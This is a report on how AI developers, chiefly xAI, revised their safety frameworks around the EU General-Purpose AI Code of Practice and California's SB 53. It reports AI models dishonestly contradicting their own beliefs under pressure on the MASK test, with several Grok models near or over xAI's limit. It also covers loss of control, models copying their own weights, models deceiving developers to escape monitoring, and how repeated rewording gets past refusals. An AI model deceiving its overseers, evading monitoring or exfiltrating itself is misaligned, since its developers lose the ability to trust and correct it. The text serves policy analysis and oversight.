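# How AI developers revised their safety frameworks around the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

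## What the EU Code and SB 53 require a safety framework to say, and when

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or a developer losing the ability to shut a model down. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and for about two years they could change them more or less as they liked.

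In July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (here called the Code) commits signatories to writing a safety framework and giving it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In September California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Between mid-2025 and late 2026 the leading developers rewrote, supplemented or replaced their frameworks, mostly around the dates these rules took effect.

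METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

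Most safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer picks a few dangers and sets a capability threshold for each, meaning a level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. It then tests its models against these thresholds and promises particular safeguards for any model that reaches one. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Version 2, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, make a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert devise a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

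Beyond that shared core, the voluntary documents varied. METR found that nine of the twelve included capability thresholds, eight included conditions for halting development, and only seven included an intention to test thoroughly enough to reveal everything a model can do. The California Legislature gave this unevenness as a reason for acting. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it credits the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice but says that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

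### What goes into a framework under the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. This threshold may prove too low. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for some five to fifteen companies, and cited estimates that hundreds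 of models would cross the threshold within a few years.

A signatory commits itself to a "state-of-the-art" framework. Under Measure 1.1 the document has to contain:

- a high-level description of the processes and measures, both current and planned, by which the developer assesses and reduces systemic risk;
- the trigger points at which it will run additional, lighter tests over a model's life (after a given amount of training compute, say, or when more users get access), with reasons for choosing them;
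- its acceptance criteria, meaning the tests a model must pass before its remaining risk counts as acceptable, together with the risk tiers behind them and a justification for both;
- a high-level account of the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- for every risk that has tiers, an estimate of when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached, with the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate;
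- whether outsiders, governments included, have a say in the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process;
- how it divides responsibility for systemic risk inside the company;
- how it will update the framework and approve the new version.

The forecast is an unusual requirement because a developer must state in writing when it expects its own products to become more dangerous. The developer may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts made jointly with competitors.

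Most of the rest depends on the acceptance criteria, which Measure 4.1 governs. A developer must define its risk tiers by what a model can do, though it may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached, so a developer whose model passes the top tier has to write another. If tiers do not suit a risk that the developer has identified itself, it may use another criterion, but it must use tiers for the four risks that the Code names.

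The developer must then justify why its criteria keep each risk, and all of them together, at an acceptable level. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests miss some of a model's capabilities, those capabilities improve after the assessment, or people get around the safeguards. But the Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each company proposes its own and defends it to the AI Office, so two signatories could meet Measure 4.1 with quite different risk tolerances.

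Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. The rule covers development as well as release, whereas a third of the voluntary frameworks in METR's count did not cover development.

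These are the four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever else it finds:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
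- harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For most companies, harmful manipulation was the new item. METR lists it among the dangers in Google DeepMind's framework and lists the similar "persuasion and manipulation" in NVIDIA's, but has no such entry for the other ten frameworks.

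Under Measure 6.1, signatories must define a security goal that names the attackers they mean to protect their models against. The goal has to cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the latter as a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the company. Insiders include AI models that might try to copy their own weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model) out of storage. The duty ends once a developer releases the weights for public download, and it does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available that way.

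### Who gets to read it

Under Measure 1.4, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework and every update within five business days of approving each. The signatory must approve the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has, or will have, a model with systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before that model reaches the market.

The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 calls for developers to publish a summarised version of the framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary if all its models are about as safe as, or safer than, models that have already been through the process. A short public document from a signatory is therefore weak evidence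 that its full framework is short, and a change in the public text may not match a change in the version the AI Office holds.

Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, each new version of a framework must carry a number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. A signatory must review its framework every twelve months from the day it put its model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that it is not following the framework. The Code lists serious incidents and near misses among such reasons. In the review, the developer must assess whether its processes still suit its current models and those it expects over the next year, and record every instance in which it departed from its framework, with the reasons. The Code does not require the developer to publish this record of departures, which is what outside readers would most want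 to see.

### The ten items in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It is the first US state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. A "large frontier developer" must have a framework. The term covers a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

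Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code lists ten subjects. The developer has to describe how it approaches each of them:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds by which it judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (it may use several tiers, but need not);
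3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the safeguards, when it decides whether to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risk and how well the safeguards work;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new report on it;
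7. protecting unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, a category that covers deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and also a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all of this happens;
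10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each listed topic, but leaves the approach itself to the developer. A developer that makes little use of third parties can cover item 5 by describing that limited use. SB 53 also has no counterpart to the Code's Measure 4.2. It prohibits a developer from releasing a model whose risks the developer considers too high only if the developer's own framework does.

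Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which gives companies one reason to word their frameworks carefully. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The same maximum applies to a company that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it is carrying out its framework. A company accused of making a misleading statement has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

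The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. For a developer at the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the largest developers earn many times that threshold. Still, before 2026 a company that broke a promise in its framework generally faced no regulatory fine for doing so.

SB 53 also defines risk more narrowly than the Code does. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped the control of its developer or user; or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list omits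 harmful manipulation and treats cyber risk differently from the Code. On a plain reading, a criminal who directs a model step by step through a large cyberattack falls outside SB 53's definition because a human is supervising, while the Code's wording about "enabling" attacks clearly covers the case. The statute also excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and losses in share value.

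SB 53 is more explicit than the EU Code about internal use. A large developer must describe its approach under item 10 and also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it shares with the Office. The summaries stay confidential.

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification for the change within 30 days. The Code also requires reasons for changes, in the changelog, but these go to the AI Office rather than the public. From January 2026 onwards, the public record should therefore include an explanation of every material change by a company the statute covers. However, the statute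 does not define "material", so the developer makes the first judgement about which edits need explaining. The developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

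New York and Illinois have since followed California. According to METR's July 2026 comparison of the laws, New York's RAISE Act requires a more detailed framework than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its framework requirement does not start until 1 January 2028. Its most distinctive requirement, a yearly independent audit of whether the developer has followed the required procedures, also starts then.

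### Who signed, and what began on 2 August 2026

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers safety frameworks. It has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

Meta refused to sign the Code. On 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Meta is still subject to the Act. Any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold and offers it in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risk, and one that has not signed the Code must satisfy the Commission through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". A developer that has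 not signed does not have to follow the Code's specific measures. According to METR's comparison, these include the duty to write a framework, which the Act itself does not impose. Under SB 53, a company within the law's scope cannot opt out of writing one.

The Act's obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Instead, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now request information, ask for access to a model in order to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. For a company at SB 53's revenue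 threshold, the maximum would be $15 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation, and the gap widens as the company's revenue grows. The Commission still describes the dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and expects to use the new powers where dialogue proves insufficient.

The obligations for general-purpose models and the AI Office's enforcement powers kept their original dates when the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the main deadline for "high-risk" AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These are systems for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and the category is unrelated to systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*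 (2026) confirmed a week after the regulation entered into force that enforcement had begun on schedule.

### The frameworks in place before SB 53 took effect

The table shows the twelve frameworks that METR listed in December 2025. By then the Code's obligations had applied for four months and SB 53 was weeks from taking effect, so the list is a baseline for the 2026 revisions. Mistral AI is absent, although it signed the Code. Its absence alone does not prove a breach, because a signatory must give the AI Office its full framework but must publish a summary only where necessary.

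| Developer | Framework as of December 2025 | Position on the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Signed |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, v2.2 | Signed |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Signed |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Not on the list of signatories |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | Signed (as Google) |
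| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Not on the list of signatories |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Refused |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Signed |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Not on the list of signatories |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Not on the list of signatories |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | Signed |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only |

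## How to tell whether a revision tightens or loosens a framework

A revision tightens a framework if the new version requires more of the developer than the old one did, and loosens it if the new version requires less. This can be hard to judge because many edits require more in one respect and less in another, and because a developer may have several earlier versions to compare against.

Tightening a framework doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, and loosening one doesn't necessarily make anyone less safe. If every new model gets full marks on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer can drop that test with little effect on safety. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They warn that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation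 from weakening unless the developer lists its changes and gives reasons for them.

### Six tests for a changed clause

Six questions, asked of one clause at a time, catch most of what an edit can do:

1. Scope: which risks and which models does the clause cover?
2. Specificity: does it contain a number or a named test, or only a general phrase?
3. Force: does the developer say that it "will" do something, or that it "may"?
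4. Decision rule: what result would stop a release or a training run?
5. Checkability: could an outsider find out whether the developer had kept its word?
6. Ease of amendment: how easily can the developer change the clause later, or get around it?

Scope often changes through small edits to lists. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of published frameworks, judges whether shortening a list is a real change by the words that introduce it. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" narrows the commitment, because the developer had guaranteed to cover every item named, whereas items after "for example" are only illustrations and can be removed without changing the commitment.

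The South Korean company Naver made its framework less specific. The 2024 version set a goal of evaluating AI systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Zhu records that the 2026 version replaced this schedule with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. This makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Naver is following its framework, because "afterwards" doesn't specify when the evaluations are due.

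A specific clause can still be lax. In both of its 2025 frameworks, xAI said it would accept a model for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Even a lax number has some value, because everyone can see if the company later relaxes it further. Stelling and colleagues make this argument for why developers should state explicitly how much risk they will tolerate.

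Zhu sorts wording into four levels of force. The strongest level includes "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain statements of practice such as "we test our models". Next come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally recommendations. The level matters more now that SB 53 holds companies to their own wording, because a company that says it "may" hire outside testers can hire none without breaking its word.

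The decision rule usually deserves the most weight. A developer can run demanding tests on every model and still keep complete discretion if it never says what result would make it stop. SB 53 leaves the stopping rule to each developer.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the statute has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A promise that the public can check, such as publishing test results on the day of release, is therefore worth more than one that only employees can confirm.

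Under SB 53, a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, as Americans for Responsible Innovation observes, although it must justify any material change. Some frameworks include clauses that let the company change its practices without publishing an update or a justification. xAI's 2025 frameworks list the safeguards built into its models and then add that the company "may change its approach from that listed above" to make improvements. xAI can therefore argue that it is still following the framework if it changes those safeguards.

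A single edit can tighten a framework in some ways and loosen it in others. For example, a developer might replace a promise to "test all new models for dangerous cyber abilities before release" with a promise to run Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, on each new flagship model and hold back any that solves more than 30. The new promise is more specific and easier to check, and it adds a decision rule. But it no longer requires the developer to test smaller models at all.

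Zhu had to give each change a single label, and so counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in some respects and weaker in others. This happened in 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments that the study classed as material. Such a rule makes it possible to add up totals, but the label doesn't show what the developer added in exchange. Recording a separate result for each test avoids this problem but doesn't produce a single overall score.

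### xAI's two definitions of catastrophe

xAI, which makes the Grok models, changed its definition of catastrophe two days before SB 53 took effect. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), last updated on 20 August, the company set out the "catastrophic malicious use events" on which it particularly focused. On 30 December it issued a successor, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), in which it focuses instead on requests that pose a "Catastrophic Risk" and quotes SB 53's definition in a footnote.

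| | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 deaths | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Cost | Over $1 billion in damages | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Likelihood | A "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk | A "foreseeable and material" risk |
| Number of incidents | Not specified | A single incident |
| Route to the harm | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control |

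The casualty figure, the change most readers will notice first, is a clear tightening, but most of the other rows are less favourable. Neither text defines "non-trivial" or "material", but a risk can be non-trivial without being material, so the December bar is probably higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls "expert-level" help "a relatively high standard". A long blackout might cost billions in lost output but damage little property, so it could have met the August cost threshold but not the December one.

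Two hypothetical attacks illustrate the difference. Both definitions concern requests that pose a risk of catastrophe, so the question for each attack is whether xAI's definition would cover a request that foreseeably risked that outcome.

In the first case, a model gives a man expert-level help in making a chemical weapon, which he releases in a railway station. Sixty people are seriously injured, nobody dies, and the damage is far less than $1 billion. The August definition does not cover this attack because it counts deaths but not injuries. The December definition covers it because more than 50 people are seriously injured in a single incident involving a chemical weapon.

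The result would change if the injuries were minor, or if the model had only repeated information available elsewhere in much the same form. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists SB 53's exclusion for such information among the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. xAI's footnote omits this exclusion, but the omission makes little difference here because the August text already allowed Grok to answer requests about information that anyone could easily find.

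In the second case, a terrorist group uses a model to find weaknesses in a power company's systems and write malicious code. Its members choose each target and approve each step. The resulting blackout kills 150 people. This attack clearly meets the August definition. Its death toll is three times the December casualty threshold, but the attack falls outside the December definition because it fits none of the listed routes. The group used no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, no one lost control of the model, and people directed the attack throughout.

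Americans for Responsible Innovation reads the statute's cyber provision the same way, summarising it as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". If the terrorists had named a target and left the model to do the rest, the attack might well have counted. Under the December wording, then, whether an attack counts depends on how closely the attackers supervised the model, even if the harm to the victims is the same.

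However, the definition matters less than it first appears to, because in both versions xAI separately promises "heightened safeguards" for prompts that pose a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That promise has no casualty threshold, so requests leading to either invented attack should trigger the safeguards under either version. The definition only determines which of these cases get particular attention. It is less clear how much the promise would protect the power grid, because xAI also says in both versions that it "currently relies on our basic refusal policy" to prevent misuse for cyberattacks, which means training and instructing its models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent.

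On the six tests, the edit comes out as follows:

- Scope moved both ways. xAI's definition gained smaller attacks, serious injuries, crimes by unsupervised models and loss of control, which the August framework had handled separately and without a casualty figure. It lost cyberattacks that people direct.
- Specificity improved somewhat. A statutory definition replaced terms such as "cyberterrorist" that xAI had never defined, though "material" and "meaningful" are still open to argument.
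- Force stayed the same, since xAI "particularly" focuses on these requests in both texts.
- The decision rule also stayed the same. Neither version ties a release to the definition. Both look instead to test results, such as whether a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- Checkability hardly changed. Anyone can look up the definition, but only xAI knows what its particular focus involves.
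- Amendment became slightly harder, because SB 53 requires xAI's framework to address catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, whatever definition the company would prefer.

The company could still stop using the statute's definition to describe its own focus, and it did so within six months. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, gives no casualty or dollar figure and covers disruption that models cause "in concert with human actors", so it again covers the attack on the power grid.

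### Which earlier text to compare with

Suppose a developer has published three versions of its framework. In the first, it promises that outside experts will test every new model before release. In the second, it promises that they will test new models "where appropriate", and in the third, that they will test at least one new model a year. Alongside the third version, the developer publishes a compliance document, a framework written to meet a law and kept separate from the voluntary one. In that document, it promises outside testing before release for every model the law covers.

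Whether the third version tightens or loosens the framework depends on which earlier version it is compared with and which documents count. It is tighter than the second version because a fixed minimum has replaced the developer's discretion, but looser than the first because most new models could now go without outside testing. If the compliance document counts too, nothing has changed since the first version for models the law covers, because the developer's current promises for them are the same.

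Each baseline has a weakness. Comparing a text with the previous version shows what one revision changed, but it misses slow drift. Five small loosenings in a row each look minor, even when they add up to a large one, and a developer that restores half of a promise it dropped a year earlier appears to be tightening its framework.

Comparing a revised framework with the strictest version its developer ever published reveals gradual loosening, but it makes a developer that promised a great deal in 2023, before anyone knew how to keep those promises, look worse than a competitor that never promised anything. The developer may have been right to drop some of those promises.

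Reading all of a developer's current documents together comes closest to showing what it is now committed to. It also keeps readers from mistaking a commitment that moved to another document for one that was dropped. Zhu categorizes moved commitments separately but still counts them as weakenings. There are only eight, so this barely affects the result.

A revision is harder to judge when a developer has both a voluntary policy and a compliance document, because the two may not bind it equally. SB 53 penalises a company for breaching its "own frontier AI framework", which the California Legislature defined broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A voluntary policy might fit that definition, but a company could argue that only its compliance document does. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.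 A developer might also withdraw a compliance document if the law behind it were repealed.

The previous version is the best default baseline for judging a revision, because both SB 53 and the Code require developers to explain what changed from it. If the revision touches a promise that the developer has weakened before, the comparison should also include the strictest earlier wording. A promise missing from the revised framework may still appear in the developer's other current documents, so readers should check those before calling it dropped.

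Sometimes the earlier text is hard to find. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, without a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but one changed which models Meta's framework covered. Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance document by the time Zhu collected the files, so nobody outside the company could check its changelog against them.

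## xAI: one document rewritten for each legal date

xAI keeps a single public safety framework, so its revisions are easier to follow than those of a developer with a separate compliance document. It published a draft in February 2025 and has issued three full versions since. The August 2025 version, which xAI had promised for May, came 18 days after the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began. The December version came two days before SB 53 took effect, and the June 2026 version about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. xAI cites SB 53 in the December version and the Code in the June version, but neither in the August version.

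### A draft full of placeholders

xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February and planned to release an updated version "within three months". That set a deadline of 10 May, which the company missed, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. Çelebi was reporting a finding by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. A second copy of the draft, which xAI (2025) dated 20 February, repeats the three-month promise. Even counting from then, the final text of 20 August was three months late.

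xAI loosened one clause in the ten days between the two copies. The first copy let Grok answer dangerous requests only from vetted, highly trusted users. The second also let it answer anyone who asked for easily found information, for example information available through an internet search.

The draft committed xAI to very little. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered no model then in use. It left its thresholds blank and gave examples of possible values. For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which poses practical laboratory problems, xAI wrote "X%" and suggested 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. xAI seems to have meant the score of a model with its safeguards switched on, since refused questions earn no marks. The draft gave similar examples for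 five other tests of dangerous knowledge or skill.

The draft contained the beginnings of a decision rule. xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate "only if" Grok's scores stayed within the stated thresholds, but added that the benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh a bad result.

The final text, which xAI issued in August, removed the six dangerous-capability thresholds that the draft had left blank, along with the "only if" rule. In their place, xAI wrote that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on how a model performs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called the loss of the thresholds the biggest difference between the two documents. That complaint is fair, although the draft's figures were only examples.

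xAI also weakened its plans for emergencies. In February it wrote that on learning of an imminent threat of serious harm it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. By August it "may notify" them if it decides that this is warranted. Shutting down a dangerous system and cutting off the users involved went from "would" to "may" in the same way. A promise to have outside experts try to break Grok's safeguards disappeared.

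Even so, the August text required more of xAI in practice, because it covered models the company was offering to customers. It listed five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, from planning an attack to laboratory methods, and barred Grok from giving detailed help with any of them. Filters check conversations for these topics and return a short refusal. The text also set two numerical limits that a model must meet before deployment.

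### What the two limits measure

xAI set its limit for biology and chemistry at an "answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries come from an internal test that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and that also includes harmless questions. The limit therefore measures how reliably Grok refuses to share dangerous knowledge. A model could know a great deal about pathogens and pass easily.

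The strictness of the limit depends mostly on the test questions, which the framework does not include. Every restricted question counts the same, so a model that answers 4 in 100 passes even if those four are the most dangerous in the set. xAI doesn't specify whether the test includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A low average failure rate also gives little protection against a persistent user. If refusals failed at random 5% of the time, someone who tried 20 different wordings would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real failures are less random, since a model may always refuse one question and always answer another, but an attacker can look for the questions it will answer.

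Later results suggest that the limit was easy to meet. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries, which means it failed to refuse about 2% and 3% respectively. xAI does not say whether these are the queries it wrote with SecureBio.

The other limit concerns honesty and uses MASK, a public test that first establishes what a model believes through neutral questions, then pressures it to say something else, for instance by having it speak for a company whose interests conflict with the truth. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) defines a response as dishonest if the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. To be deployed, a model had to be dishonest on fewer than half of the questions.

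xAI had used the lenient figure of 50% as an example in February. The test is also a rather indirect measure of loss of control, the risk xAI uses it to assess. A model may be willing to let its developer shut it down even if it repeats a false sales claim on request. Another might hide its actions when working as an agent, despite being honest in conversation.

On 26 August, six days after the date on the framework, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, which was still over the limit. It released the model anyway, saying that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. xAI suggested that its safety training might have contributed to the rate, because it teaches the model to answer every query that does not show clear intent to do something prohibited.

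This explanation is weak because the framework contained no exemption for programming models, and xAI acknowledged in the same model card that customers could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general chat model. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that loss of control is arguably a greater risk for a model that acts on a computer than for one that only chats. Her article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of the companies' policies.

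xAI had a better argument available. Its framework allowed that for a particular type of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A company relying on that clause could say that it had never promised to hold back every model that missed the limit. But xAI didn't invoke the clause in the model card, and a reader would have had no way to tell how it had weighed the benefits.

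Later releases came close to the limit. Grok 4 Fast, released in September 2025, had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's model catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. It therefore met the limit only when it reasoned. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI judged the model's overall risk of loss of control to be low. Gallagher puts the dishonesty rate of Grok 4.1 Thinking, released in November, at 49%.

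Drew reported the programming model's result in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, in the week that Newsom signed SB 53, and suggested that xAI should heed the new law. SB 53 was not yet in effect, so xAI faced no penalty under it. A similar release after 1 January 2026 could have led to a fine, unless the clause about benefits excused it.

### Seven sentences for SB 53

xAI nevertheless kept both numbers when it revised the framework on 30 December. It renamed the document, added a sentence declaring that it complies with SB 53, and took over the statute's definition of catastrophe. Beyond that, xAI answered the statute's ten items with seven new sentences and a clause. The table sets them beside the items they address. "Risk owners" are employees whom xAI makes responsible for a particular risk.

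| SB 53 item | What xAI added in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Standards and best practices | References to two risk-management standards, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and to practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. xAI evaluates these in annual reviews. |
| 4. Review before deployment | Reviews cover test results and how well safeguards work. |
| 4 and 10. Internal use | xAI reviews catastrophic risks "like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". |
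| 6. Updates to the framework | Updates come before the launch of major new capabilities and in response to incidents. |
| 7. Security of model weights | Encryption, access controls based on an employee's role, and real-time monitoring against unauthorised transfer. |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | Risk owners watch for incidents through testing, automated alerts and public comments on X. |
| 9. Internal governance | Risk owners carry out periodic audits to enforce the framework. |

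For thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment (items 2, 3 and 5), xAI relied on what it had written in August. It said little about third-party assessment beyond mentioning outside assessments of its models' hacking skills and saying that it "may" give qualified outside testers unredacted versions of what it publishes.

Most of the new sentences are as brief as they look in the table. The 13-word sentence on internal use is meant to cover two of the statute's items, but it omits what xAI looks for and what finding would stop the rollout. The people responsible for managing a risk also audit whether the company is managing it properly, so the audits are not independent. xAI answered only half of item 6, explaining when it would update the framework but not how it decides that a model has changed enough to require a new public report.

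These additions still tighten the framework slightly. xAI wrote nearly all of them as plain statements of what it does, without "may" or "intend to", and SB 53 requires the company to follow them. A California prosecutor could in principle ask to see the audits. Since SB 53 requires only a description of each item, a sentence or two on each may be enough to comply.

The rest of the text barely changed. xAI repeated its assessment that outside tests showed its "current models" to be less capable at hacking than a human professional, although it had released new models since August. It again said it planned to add more thresholds but added none, and it kept the clause that let benefits outweigh a bad test result. It also kept a sentence that mentions deception and sycophancy twice by mistake.

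xAI's testing had moved further than its text by the following spring. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, follows the August framework and sorts its tests into that document's three kinds of behaviour. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, the company applies the December framework but also tests for harmful manipulation, which that framework never mentions. The likeliest reason for the new test is the Code, which names that risk, and xAI added it to its public framework less than three months later.

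### The rewrite for the EU

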